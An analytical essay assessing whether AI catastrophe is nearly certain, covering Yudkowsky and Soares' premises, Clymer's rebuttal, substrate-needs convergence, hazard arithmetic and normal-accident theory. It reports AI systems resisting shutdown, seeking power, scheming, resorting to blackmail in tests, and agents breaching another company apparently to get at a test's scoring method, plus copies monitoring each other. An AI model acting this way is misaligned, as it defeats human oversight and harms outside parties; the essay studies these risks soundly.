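Yudkowsky's main evidence for the first premise is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people invented contraception once they were clever enough. He also gives a general reason to expect the same of AI. Training corrects a system's false beliefs about the world because they lead to wrong predictions, but it doesn't correct a bad goal that happens to produce good behaviour in every training example. He concludes that as AI gets smarter, its abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does. He also doesn't expect AI to accept correction, because being switched off would stop it from completing nearly any task, even fetching coffee. MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut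 it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown itself.

*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to one of the book's critics, briefly states the second premise: an AI with almost any long-term goal will want power and resources, and humans compete for those resources and might switch the AI off.

Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from the third premise. He expects that ordinary science would solve the problem given a hundred years and unlimited retries. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a century in the future. He would also settle for a powerful AI with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He is therefore forecasting what engineers will manage on the first attempt with the methods they have, and he offers no proof that the task is impossible.

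### Unknown moves, known winner

Yudkowsky and Soares say that where the system ends up is an easy call. In his review of their book, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, lists some forecasts they don't make: when somebody will build superintelligence, whether it will grow out of today's language models, and how it would outwit people. They call these hard calls because small changes in the world could alter the answers.

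Chess is the usual example. Stockfish, a free chess program, will beat any grandmaster, but the grandmaster cannot say which moves it will play. If he could, he would play as well as it does. The result is predictable all the same, and the Elo rating system, which chess players use to measure strength, shows how predictable:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the difference between the two players' ratings, and a draw counts as half a win. The best programs' ratings are some 800 points above those of the best humans, which implies an expected score of about 99 percent. The comparison is rough, because programs earn their ratings mostly against each other, but they also have a long record of beating people.

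The prediction that the ice cube will melt rests on a tested theory. Physicists assume that an isolated system is equally likely to be in any of its possible microscopic arrangements, and more than a century of experiments support this assumption. For a 20-gram cube in a glass of water at 80°C, the arrangements in which the ice has melted outnumber those in which it is whole by a factor with more than 10²³ digits.

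Superintelligence has no track record comparable to millions of chess games, and nobody has a tested theory of what goals training gives a system. Yudkowsky relies on evolution, which he calls "our one data point" for a process that optimises for one thing and produces a general intelligence that wants other things. A single case can show that such a result is possible and make a repetition more plausible, but it can't support a prediction as strongly as millions of games can.

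The chess example supports part of the argument, that something much better than people at getting what it wants will usually get it. But even this depends on the starting position. A grandmaster with an extra queen should beat Stockfish in a slow game, and humans would start with all the factories and power stations. Yudkowsky thinks this advantage would not last, because a sufficiently capable system with an internet connection could persuade or pay people to help it build its own infrastructure.

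But the chess example doesn't support the claim about what the AI will want. Programmers wrote the rules for winning into Stockfish, so everybody knows its goal before the game begins. Predicting that everyone dies also requires knowing that a superintelligence's goals won't include keeping people alive. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives a more cautious version of the easy call, saying that by default people lose control of superhuman AI, with consequences severe enough to threaten humanity's survival. Concluding from this that everyone dies depends on the premise about the AI's goals.

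### What a count leaves out

On the book's website, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* addresses an objection to that premise. An AI might pick up billions of preferences, one of them for "free people getting what they want", and spend a billionth of the universe's resources on it, which would be plenty for humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares think this hope is an illusion because the AI's other preferences would distort this one, just as people who love nature might still remove child-killing mosquitoes from it if they could. The phrase can also be interpreted in too many ways. An AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that nematodes, the most numerous animals, count as people too. They offer these as examples and say they expect something stranger.

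This is a counting argument, in which a good outcome is unlikely because very few of the possible outcomes are good. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares it to a creationist argument about proteins. Creationists calculate that only a tiny fraction of possible proteins do anything useful, sometimes one in 10⁷⁷ or less, and infer that evolution could not have found any. But evolution modifies proteins that already work rather than drawing new ones at random. The proteins with which people see red and green, for example, are about 96 percent similar. Gyges argues that AI developers also search near what they already have, starting from human writing and existing models, rather than drawing minds at random.

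The objection is easier to assess with a formula. Let f be the fraction of possible goals that leave room for humans, and let w be the factor by which training favours such a goal over one that doesn't. Then

P(room for humans) = f × w / (f × w + 1 − f)

If f is one in a million and training favors no outcome, so that w is 1, the probability is one in a million. If w is a million, it is about 50 percent. A count estimates f but not w. This doesn't matter for the ice cube, because physicists have tested the rule that every arrangement is equally likely. Nobody has tested such a rule for the goals of trained systems, and in general trained systems are nothing like random draws. There are about 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 characters made of letters and spaces, and if English carries roughly one bit per character, only about 10³⁰ of them are English. Training a language model overcomes these odds of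 about 10¹¹³ to 1, although counting alone would suggest that no program could ever write a sentence.

Yudkowsky has a better argument than simply counting all possible goals. Developers can see whether a model writes English, so they can reward that directly, but they cannot see its goals. They can reward only behaviour, and many different goals would produce the same behaviour in every training example, so the rewards do not select among them. Yudkowsky would count only those goals. Gyges agrees that this argument is better but says it still relies on counting possible goals.

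That is correct, because a learning system can favour one solution over another even when both fit the examples equally well. Machine-learning researchers call this its inductive bias. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although infinitely many rules fit. If "do what the instructions mean" is an easy rule for systems trained on human writing to learn, w could be enormous. If "do whatever earns approval" is easier to learn, w could be less than 1. With f at one in a million, near-certainty of a bad outcome requires w to be below about 53,000, and nobody knows how to measure w.

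A bad future also need not involve human extinction, and people survive in several of the futures on the book's website. One reader, commenting on a critique of the book, was 95 percent sure that AI would take over if somebody built superintelligence soon, but put the chance of everyone dying after a takeover at only 10 to 30 percent. By his figures, the chance that everyone dies is between 9.5 and 28.5 percent. He expected the survivors to have no more than a trivial share of the universe, which he did not regard as a good outcome. In a debate with Soares, Paul Christiano likewise argued that AI might be at least somewhat nice to people, as people are somewhat nice to animals. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly...* tries to revive that debate. The second premise is therefore easier to defend as a claim about losing control of the future than as a claim about extinction.

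### Clymer's reply

That reader was commenting on *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer. Clymer thinks an AI takeover is plausible but disputes Yudkowsky's claim that it is more than 98 percent likely. He thinks the book's arguments are compatible with any probability from 10 to 90 percent.

According to Clymer, the book's core argument is about the new options AI will have after training. Developers will train AI to follow instructions on tasks they can grade, in settings where it cannot do much harm. Later it will have choices that never came up in training, such as replacing people with puppets that say "you are so helpful." No reward in training taught it to reject those choices, so nobody can know that it will.

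He gives two accounts of how this could turn out well. In the first, developers build AI about as capable as a very good human researcher, and its habit of following instructions survives even when it has unlimited power. Clymer thinks this is at least plausible with ordinary methods. People who trained models to follow instructions in English found that the models also followed them in other languages, probably because the models had already learnt from their reading what an instruction is. He also turns the evolution example around. Most people still want children, and would rather have their own than a genetically superior stranger's, so evolution's aim carried over fairly well after all. (Though hardly anyone seems to want as many descendants as possible, which is what natural selection rewarded.)

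Developers could then run, say, 10,000 copies of the trustworthy researcher at ten times human speed, which would produce 100,000 years of research in a year. Clymer expects the copies to find methods that people have missed. They would build a successor slightly more capable than themselves, which would build another, and so on, so they would not have to align a vast superintelligence themselves.

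The second account requires less of the first AI, which would not have to pass what Clymer calls the "god emperor test" by holding unlimited power without abusing it. He says most humans would fail. A kind and seemingly ethical college friend told him that, given the chance, he would kill everyone and replace them with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. The first AI need only follow instructions reliably on research tasks that would take a human expert a year. Developers would ask it to build a system they could trust with two-year tasks, then ask that system to build the next. Many one-year agents could jointly grade a two-year agent, or test it on questions from historical records whose answers only they had. Clymer hopes that partial obedience would lead to fuller obedience at each step.

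Yudkowsky and Soares had already rejected plans like this in a passage of the book that Clymer quotes. They say that a merely human-level AI could not solve the problem, and that an AI smarter than humanity's geniuses would be too dangerous to trust until someone had solved it. Clymer replies that the work needs many competent researchers, not a super-genius. He understands why a system might go wrong when its circumstances change drastically, but not why anyone should be nearly sure that an AI trained on one-year research tasks will disobey on other one-year research tasks.

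Readers who agreed with the book complained that Clymer had assumed what he needed to show, since a trustworthy human-level researcher would already solve much of the problem. They also doubted that anyone could train one. In an early experiment, a simulated hand learnt to look as if it were holding a ball, because human graders couldn't tell the difference. An AI could similarly learn to write alignment plans that only look right. Another reader argued that a year of original research requires general reasoning, and that a system capable of it may also reason about why it should follow instructions. That reader still considered 98 percent overconfident.

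One critic observed that even if alignment had a 98 percent chance of surviving each step, the risk of failure would grow with the number of steps. Ten doublings would take Clymer's agents from one-year tasks to thousand-year tasks, and at 98 percent a step, alignment would survive all ten steps 82 percent of the time. Being 95 percent sure of failure over ten steps requires each step's chance of success to be at most 74 percent. With 150 steps, 98 percent each would be low enough. The calculation assumes the steps are independent, and they might not be. A flaw hidden in the first system could pass to all the others, or later systems could repair earlier mistakes.

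The same critic objected to Clymer's remark that the outcome "could go either way", using the last digit of 139!, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to 139, as an analogy. That digit must be 0 because 10 is one of the numbers multiplied, but someone who hasn't worked this out might give each digit a 10 percent chance. The critic believes Yudkowsky has found reasoning about AI that is longer but about as hard to doubt once seen.

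The example does show that not knowing the answer doesn't justify saying 50 percent. But anyone who knows how to multiply can check the argument about 139! in a few seconds, and everyone who checks it agrees, whereas Clymer, Christiano and others have studied the argument about AI for years and do not agree. Clymer answered that the questions about AI are messy and that no argument for doom is as simple and precise as the one about 139!. His two accounts are too sketchy to show that superintelligence would be safe, and he doesn't claim that they do. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 98 percent has to be nearly certain that both of them fail, along with every similar plan.

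### The only try that counts

Clymer relies on a long series of small steps, but Yudkowsky doubts that these remove the danger. He makes his case in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), mostly with stories about engineers. NASA knew that nobody could repair its Viking 1 lander on Mars in person, so it built the lander to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect the ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, which the lander needed to receive a correction, and they never regained contact.

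Yudkowsky draws a similar lesson from Mars Observer, a probe that NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was fuel vapour that leaked through a valve and built up over eleven months in zero gravity. NASA's engineers knew the relevant physics, had experience with earlier probes and could test equipment on the ground, but no ground test had reproduced those eleven months. Yudkowsky argues that experiments on weak AI have a worse version of this problem, because an AI that cannot defeat humanity may behave differently once it can.

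Christiano's main objection is that Yudkowsky conflates the claim that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they cannot learn anything about it from earlier failures. In a passage that a reader quoted under *Irretrievability*, Christiano says people will be able to learn a lot from trial and error. Yudkowsky denies ever claiming that they would learn nothing. Another commenter therefore thought the real disagreement was over how much of what people learn from weaker systems will still hold for stronger ones, and found nothing in the essay that settles this.

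The examples don't establish near-certainty either. Yudkowsky says that space probes succeed more often than not, so having only one try is compatible with a failure rate below one half. He argues for near-certainty on the grounds that AI companies understand their systems far less well than NASA understands space. He compares the companies to medieval alchemists, and says an aerospace engineer asked to build a contagious virus that stops ageing would refuse, because nobody has an adequate theory of what such a virus would be. If the comparison is right, failure is close to certain, but because people know so little about what they are building, which is already the first premise.

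*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that the book assumes a sharp threshold between AI too weak to help with alignment and AI too dangerous to trust. A commenter there replies that gradual progress makes no difference, because people must still generalise from systems whose failures they can survive to systems whose failures they can't. People do have to generalise in this way, but how much the two kinds of system differ still matters. Under *The Problem*, another LessWrong post, a commenter estimated that three years of work with nearly human-level AI would cut the probability of a takeover by about two thirds. That would lower a 95 percent estimate to about 32 percent.

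### How trained systems behave

Clymer and his critics also argued over evidence from 2025. A study that year tested some of OpenAI's models for scheming, or covertly pursuing aims that conflict with what the developers want. It found scheming, which further training reduced but did not eliminate. One critic compared this with Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming. If such a finding had a 25 percent chance under Carlsmith's view and a 75 percent chance under a view closer to MIRI's, it favours MIRI's view by 3 to 1. That is about 1.6 bits of evidence, or an eighth of the amount needed to go from 1 to 99 percent confidence. The critic admitted that MIRI's side had probably not published a prediction in advance.

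Clymer replied that the bad behaviour was mostly rare and that some of the tests were ambiguous. In a well-known experiment, Anthropic's models had resorted to blackmail. When Clymer removed a line telling the model to do anything to achieve its goals, blackmail became much less common, and when he added an instruction not to subvert company policy, the rate fell to a few percent. One of the study's authors answered that in some tests the models had plainly deceived people for reasons of their own, even with no goal in the prompt. The author added that even reducing the rate to zero would not prove much, because a system might only have learnt when to behave.

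Clymer was also reassured because, in his experience, models that rarely scheme usually report each other when one does. Developers can therefore use copies of a model to watch other copies.

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 weakens that defence. More than half of OpenAI's agents joined the attack, so the misbehaviour was not limited to a few copies among many honest ones. The incident is somewhat less alarming because OpenAI had wanted the agents to break into things, though not into another company.

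The most important fact for the first premise is that the agents seem to have been after the test's scoring method. Developers train such agents by rewarding high scores, so this looks like a goal that training instilled, even though OpenAI had not intended it. The breach is good evidence that in 2026 a leading developer could not reliably give its agents the goals it intended. But it does little to show that training could leave a system with almost any goal, because someone who knew how developers reward these agents could have guessed that they would care about scores.

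Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that a superintelligence devoted to earning rewards would also kill everyone, to keep permanent control of the source of its rewards. This version of his argument requires only that the AI have a simple, predictable and wrong goal, so it doesn't depend on counting possible goals. But developers can look for a predictable fault and try to train it out. They have not yet succeeded, and we cannot tell from the evidence so far whether they will before somebody builds a system powerful enough to make the fault fatal.

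### Where the confidence has to come from

Near-certainty depends most on the first premise. The third is nearly a truism, since people can't correct a mistake that has killed them, and it leads to catastrophe only if the first critical attempt fails. The second is persuasive if a system's goals are more or less arbitrary, but much less so if training pushes them strongly towards what people want. The first premise is about how strongly training pushes those goals, and in which direction.

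The premise also has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version is that current methods do not reliably give a system the goals its developers intend, and the breach of Hugging Face supports it well. Near-certainty requires the stronger version, which is that the first system able to kill everyone will almost surely have goals that exclude people, no matter what its developers have learnt from weaker systems by then.

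If someone gives the second and third premises a 98 percent chance each, given the premises before it, she has to be about 99 percent sure of the stronger version of the first to be 95 percent sure of catastrophe by this argument. If she also allows a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by some other route if the argument fails, she still has to be about 98 percent sure of the first premise. If she takes catastrophe to mean that everyone dies, and agrees with the reader who put the chance of that after a takeover at no more than 30 percent, even certainty about the first premise would not make her 95 percent sure of catastrophe.

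## Can feedback, selection and limits of control make catastrophe inevitable?

Yudkowsky and Soares base their case on what a superintelligence would want. Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, thinks this hardly matters in the long run. He argues that even an AI that started with exactly the goals its makers intended would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, because of what happens to any machinery that has to maintain itself. The theory is called substrate-needs convergence, where "substrate" means a system's physical material. Remmelt Ellen, whom Landry mentored, has defended it at length. The introduction to a series of posts on the theory, *Substrate Needs Convergence*, claims that a self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with biological life is impossible in principle. If this is right, someone could be nearly certain of catastrophe without knowing how well training works.

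### From worn-out parts to extinction

The theory is about AI that can survive without people, running its own mines, refineries, chip factories and power stations. Ellen calls this AI "fully autonomous" in *Deconfusing AI and Evolution* and does not expect anyone to develop it in the next few years.

The system's parts wear out, so it has to keep making new ones, and no two are exactly alike. Its software also has to keep changing, because the system must keep learning about a changing world. At any moment it therefore contains an enormous number of slightly different pieces of hardware and code.

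To keep all these pieces working towards its goals, the system has to detect what they are doing, predict the consequences and correct whatever goes wrong. It cannot do this completely, because sensors pick up only part of what happens, models leave things out, and some programs have to be run to find out what they will do. Will Petillo, who summarises the theory in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* without endorsing it, compares a gas with three bodies orbiting each other. The random movements of gas molecules average out, so the pressure is predictable. For the three bodies, a tiny error in measuring their positions grows until the forecast is useless. According to the theory, the effects of a planet-wide AI would be more like the orbits.

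Some pieces will have unforeseen effects that happen to help them last longer or get copied more often, and those pieces will become more common without anyone planning it. Ellen gives the example of *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that makes rats lose their fear of cat urine. Cats then eat the rats, and the parasite reproduces inside the cats. So a very simple organism can redirect the behaviour of a much more capable one.

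Conditions that help machinery also tend to harm people. Making silicon chips takes temperatures above 1,400°C and chemicals deadly to humans, and hardware tolerates a much wider range of conditions than bodies do. As the self-promoting pieces spread, they gradually turn the Earth into a place that suits machines. Human industry damages the environment too, but Petillo points out that people, unlike the machinery, have a reason to stop because they depend on that environment.

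One reader asked how a single superintelligence could evolve if it had no rivals. Ellen answers that any superintelligence is a population of parts, and selection can act on those parts, as it does on cancer cells inside one person.

### The missing proof

Most of these steps are plausible, but together they only describe a danger. To show that extinction is inevitable, Landry and Ellen also need the premise that an AI would require more control to preserve its original goals than any system can have. Petillo does not prove this premise and claims only that the theory is plausible. In the comments under *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, he says the premise depends on complicated mathematics from control theory that he does not understand well enough to write about. Another reader asked for a link to the proof and received a long reply asking for patience.

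Complete control is impossible, but safety may not require it. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without tracking individual air molecules. Ellen accepts a standard short of complete control, under which autonomous AI would be safe enough if someone could guarantee that its chance of causing human extinction over, say, 500 years was below some low limit. An impossibility proof would have to show that no design could meet that standard.

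General limits on prediction do not show that AI catastrophe is inevitable. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, shows that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way. Yet in 2009 engineers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification, because they had to check only one program, which they had written with the proof in mind. A system that rewrites itself would be far harder to check, but the theorem does not rule out checking it.

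Ellen also argues that selection must occur, because at least one of quadrillions of variants will almost certainly have some advantage at some point. He is right, but the variants that are selected don't always take over. Cancer cells outgrow their neighbours, yet most people die of something else. Petillo says that as a system becomes more complex, the amount of control it needs grows faster than the capacity to control it. Elephants are a partial counterexample. They have perhaps a hundred times as many cells as people, yet Lisa Abegglen and colleagues estimated in 2015 that about 5 percent of elephants die of cancer, compared with 11 to 25 percent of people. Elephants have some 20 copies of a gene that suppresses tumours, while people have one.

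Ellen has a good reply to examples like this. Evolution preserves elephants' defences against cancer because they keep elephants alive to breed. A safeguard that protects humans does nothing for the machinery and may hold it back, so selection would tend to remove it. This is a reason to expect steady pressure against such safeguards, but it doesn't establish how strong that pressure would be.

### Selection against correction

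A simple model shows what the outcome depends on. Suppose that each time the system copies or replaces its parts, self-promoting pieces have an advantage s over the others, and a controller finds and removes a fraction c of them. Then

ratio of self-promoting to other pieces after a cycle = ratio before × (1 + s) × (1 − c)

Without a controller, a variant with a 1 percent advantage that starts as one piece in a quadrillion would make up half the system after about 3,470 cycles. That would take under ten years if a cycle lasts a day, as it might for software, 289 years if a cycle lasts a month, and more than 17,000 years if a cycle lasts five years, as it might for hardware.

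Ellen puts the time to human extinction at "at most hundreds of years", but says that calculating actual rates is beyond his expertise. He cites a trend in energy use, which he thinks would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. By a rough calculation, energy use would have to grow by about 3 percent a year for that whole period, while recent growth has been between 1 and 2 percent. The trend also has nothing to do with selection among machine parts, and would be just as alarming if nobody ever built autonomous AI.

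A controller that removes just under 1 percent of the self-promoting pieces in each cycle cancels a 1 percent advantage, so their ratio to the others stops growing. If it removes half of them, that ratio falls by almost half each cycle. New ones will keep appearing, but they will stay rare.

Ellen would object that no variant has a constant advantage. The gene for sickle-cell disease, for example, protects carriers where malaria is common and is a burden elsewhere. His stronger objection is that a controller removes only what it can detect. If one self-promoting piece in a thousand is undetectable, removing all the others delays the takeover by only about 700 cycles, because the undetectable ones keep multiplying.

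For extinction to be inevitable, then, some harmful pieces must remain undetectable forever. That seems unlikely, because anything that could kill everyone would have to change the air, the temperature, the food supply or something else people need. A controller could monitor those conditions and shut down whatever was disturbing them, even without knowing which code was responsible. But the controller's own parts would also wear out and change, and Ellen asks what would correct its errors.

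Engineers can partly address this with redundancy. If a system stores three copies of each bit, each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, then a majority vote gives the wrong answer about three times in a trillion. Adding copies makes errors rarer still. Ellen agrees that this works for stored data, but says learned behaviour is different because there is no reference copy of correct behaviour to compare it with. One of his readers suggested using a fixed core to supervise other systems that adapt. Ellen's objection is weaker in that case, because the controller never has to learn. He thinks a core too rigid to drift would also be too rigid to deal with a changing world, but he has not shown where that trade-off lies.

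Another commenter imagined a superintelligence with a hundred layers of defence, each able to report a fault in the others. If every layer had an independent 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, the chance of all of them failing in the same year would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰. That figure is so small mainly because the failures are assumed to be independent. If there were also a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a fault that disabled every layer at once, the probability of total failure would reach 95 percent after about 30,000 years.

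A defender of the theory cited the Boeing jet that lost a door panel in flight in January 2024. Workers had left out the bolts and inspectors hadn't noticed, even though Boeing and its regulator had been on their guard since two earlier crashes. The accident is a fair example of one mistake getting through several layers of control, but it doesn't show that errors inevitably build up to total failure, because the pilots landed the plane and nobody died.

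The same commenter also suggested that a well-meaning superintelligence would foresee the problem and avoid it, for example by refusing to automate some essential task so that it always depended on people. Petillo replied that somebody else would then build an AI without this restriction, which would make the safe one irrelevant. He may be right, but this is a forecast about competition between developers. If the theory depends on that forecast, it no longer shows that safe autonomous AI is impossible in principle. It shows that such AI would be under lasting pressure that its makers would have to resist, but not how hard resisting it would be.

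### Domestic and feral AI

Other people who apply evolution to AI make more modest claims. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition among companies and armies would favour AI systems that look after themselves, because people would hand more and more power to whichever systems were most effective. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich wrote *The Selfish Machine* largely in answer to him, according to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). It compares AI development to the domestication of animals. Breeders choose docile dogs to breed from, so the survival of the fittest does not produce selfish dogs. Developers likewise decide which models to copy, and can choose obedient ones even in a ruthless market.

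In domestication, breeders get what they select for, which is not always what they want. People who bred bulldogs for flat faces got dogs that struggle to breathe. Similarly, if companies choose models mainly by their test scores or by how much customers like them, they may get systems that are good at appearing obedient. But this danger would come from careless selection, and companies can change their criteria.

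In April 2026 Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, similarly distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people control which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they do not. They think AI safety researchers have paid too little attention to the possibility that AI could evolve. Yet the press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research quotes Szathmáry as saying only that "if we fail to act, we may" see AI replace or dominate humans. The group recommends that people keep complete control over how AI systems reproduce, which would make little sense if they thought such control was impossible.

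Boudry reports in *What Does AI Want?* that the journal has since published his objections with a short reply. The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. Boudry and Friederich accept that superintelligent AI could be a grave danger if it "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. The argument from natural selection therefore supports the claim that feral AI could be dangerous, but not that extinction is certain, and whether AI goes feral depends on what people do.

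### Safe for ever

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has put the probability of doom at 99.9 percent or more. In 2024 Lex Fridman asked him how likely superintelligent AI was to destroy human civilisation within a hundred years. He replied that controlling it would be like building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as perpetual motion. He argued that even if developers keep one model safe, and then the next, AI systems will go on improving, modifying themselves and dealing with malicious people, and a single failure could leave no chance to recover.

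He also argues that perfect control is incoherent. If someone orders a perfectly obedient AI to disobey, it cannot carry out the order whatever it does. This shows that no machine can obey every conceivable order, but it has no bearing on whether people will survive, because they never need to give that order.

The argument from unlimited time is more serious, and it is possible to check the arithmetic. Let h₁ be the probability of catastrophe in the first year, h₂ the probability in the second year if nothing has happened in the first, and so on. These yearly probabilities are called hazards. Then

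P(catastrophe within T years) = 1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T)

If the hazard stays at 1 percent a year, the cumulative probability of catastrophe reaches 95 percent after about 298 years and keeps rising towards 100 percent. Yampolskiy's conclusion holds for any constant hazard, however small, but may not hold if the hazard falls over time.

| Yearly hazard | Catastrophe within 100 years | Catastrophe ever |
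|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 63% | 100% |
| 1% at first, falling by 5% of its value each year | 18% | 18% |
| 10% at first, falling by 5% of its value each year | 87% | 87% |
| 1% in year 1, a half of that in year 2, a third in year 3, and so on | 5% | 100% |

In the second row, the hazards for all future years add up to only 20 percentage points, so humanity has an 82 percent chance of surviving forever, although no year is completely safe. Catastrophe is certain in the long run only if the hazards add up to infinity. For a 95 percent chance of catastrophe, small hazards must add up to about 300 percentage points. A hazard that starts at 1 percent reaches this total only if it falls by no more than about a third of a percent of its value each year.

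The last row shows why "eventually" needs a timescale. Its hazards add up to infinity, so catastrophe is certain eventually. But the probability doesn't reach 95 percent for about 10¹³⁰ years, long after the Sun has died.

Some dangers become rarer as people gain experience. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the risk of dying on a commercial flight had fallen from one in 350,000 boardings around 1970 to one in 13.7 million around 2020, or by roughly 7 percent a year. Airlines achieved this largely by investigating crashes, but nobody would be left to investigate human extinction. The hazard from AI can therefore fall only if people learn from smaller accidents or from theory. It could also rise as systems become more powerful. If the annual hazard starts at 0.1 percent and grows by 10 percent a year, the cumulative probability of catastrophe reaches 95 percent in about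 60 years.

A 1 percent hazard can also reflect uncertainty about whether there is any hazard. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI carries a 2 percent hazard every year forever and that it carries none. Her probability of catastrophe in the first year is 1 percent, as in the table's first row, but her probability that it ever happens is 50 percent, because she gives half her credence to there being no hazard. If humanity survives for a century, her credence in the 2 percent hazard should fall to about 12 percent and her estimate of the next year's hazard to about 0.2 percent.

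For Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent to be right within the hundred years Fridman asked about, the annual risk of catastrophe would have to average almost 7 percent. The risk could be that high, but the impossibility of perpetual safety does not show that it is. His argument does establish that catastrophe will eventually occur if the annual risk never falls below some fixed level above zero. Whether the risk stays above such a level depends on whether people can keep making AI safer.

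### Accidents that are normal

A well-known theory about industrial disasters offers a reason to think that feedback, selection and limits of control can't make catastrophe inevitable. On 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stopped. Emergency pumps started, but workers had left the pumps' valves closed after maintenance. A relief valve then opened and failed to shut again. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had shut, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close. The operators misread the situation and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor core melted.

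In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that no amount of care would entirely prevent accidents like this in some systems. He attributed this to two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot immediately understand. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to another, with little slack and few chances to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely disrupts the others. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled.

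Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the others. The builders of the Fermi reactor near Detroit added zirconium inside it as a safety measure. In 1966 a piece of the zirconium came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they result from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he wrote. He considered system accidents rare and attributed most disasters to more ordinary causes, such as a single failed component or bad management. He also did not claim that every system accident is a catastrophe, and the one at Three Mile Island caused no known deaths.

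These distinctions greatly affect the probability of extinction. Suppose an AI system has a 1 percent chance each year of a serious system accident, and one such accident in a thousand escalates until it kills everyone. The chance of extinction is then 1 in 100,000 each year, and the cumulative chance takes about 300,000 years to reach 95 percent. Perrow's theory is about the chance of an accident. Near-certainty depends just as much on the chance that an accident kills everyone, and judging that requires going back to arguments about how AI would behave once it had escaped control.

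In the 1980s a group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin began studying organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. They looked at aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power company. Carrier crews, many of them new to the job, launch and land jets about a minute apart on a short, crowded deck, yet serious accidents are rare. The researchers attributed this to constant training, overlapping checks, and a culture in which people report their own mistakes and even the most junior sailor can stop a landing. In an emergency, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank.

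Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He had expected the record to favour the optimists, but found a long list of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong bell rang because someone had miswired the alarm, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed interceptors, believing war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Sagan took such incidents as support for Perrow. An optimist could reply that they all ended safely. There has been no accidental nuclear war in some eighty years, but that record is compatible with a yearly hazard of zero or of 1 percent. Even at 1 percent, the chance of getting through that long without one is 45 percent.

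AI agents fit Perrow's description well. The agents that broke into Hugging Face interacted in a way OpenAI had not intended, and faster than any human supervisor could follow. AI companies also lack much of what made the carriers reliable. A carrier's crew repeats the same operations thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly, while AI developers replace their systems every few months. So there is good reason to expect more accidents, although engineers who accept much of Perrow's diagnosis have developed methods for designing around the problems he identified. Perrow advised abandoning nuclear weapons and nuclear power because he judged their dangers greater than their benefits, a judgment that doesn't require disaster to be nearly certain.

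### Losing control slowly

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that discussions of AI risk concentrate too much on a sudden takeover. Her paper *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, first circulated in 2024, distinguishes such "decisive" risks from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society over the years until it can no longer recover from a shock. Her scenario combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. AI can make each of these worse, and each makes the others harder to deal with.

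Accumulated damage could greatly increase the hazard even if shocks became no more common. Suppose a severe shock comes once every ten years on average. If society has a 1 percent chance of never recovering from each shock, the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year, and collapse becomes 95 percent likely after about 3,000 years. If accumulated damage raises that chance to 20 percent, the hazard is about 2 percent a year, and collapse becomes 95 percent likely after about 150 years. Kasirzadeh does not offer figures like these. She presents accumulative risk as a plausible hypothesis that deserves as much attention as decisive risk, and does not claim that society is bound to collapse.

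Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a different slow route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to spread it. Once AI can do all of this more cheaply, that need disappears, along with much of the pressure to keep people well off. This can happen without any AI seeking power or deceiving anyone. Each company or government that replaces people with machines may be acting sensibly, because those that refuse will fall behind.

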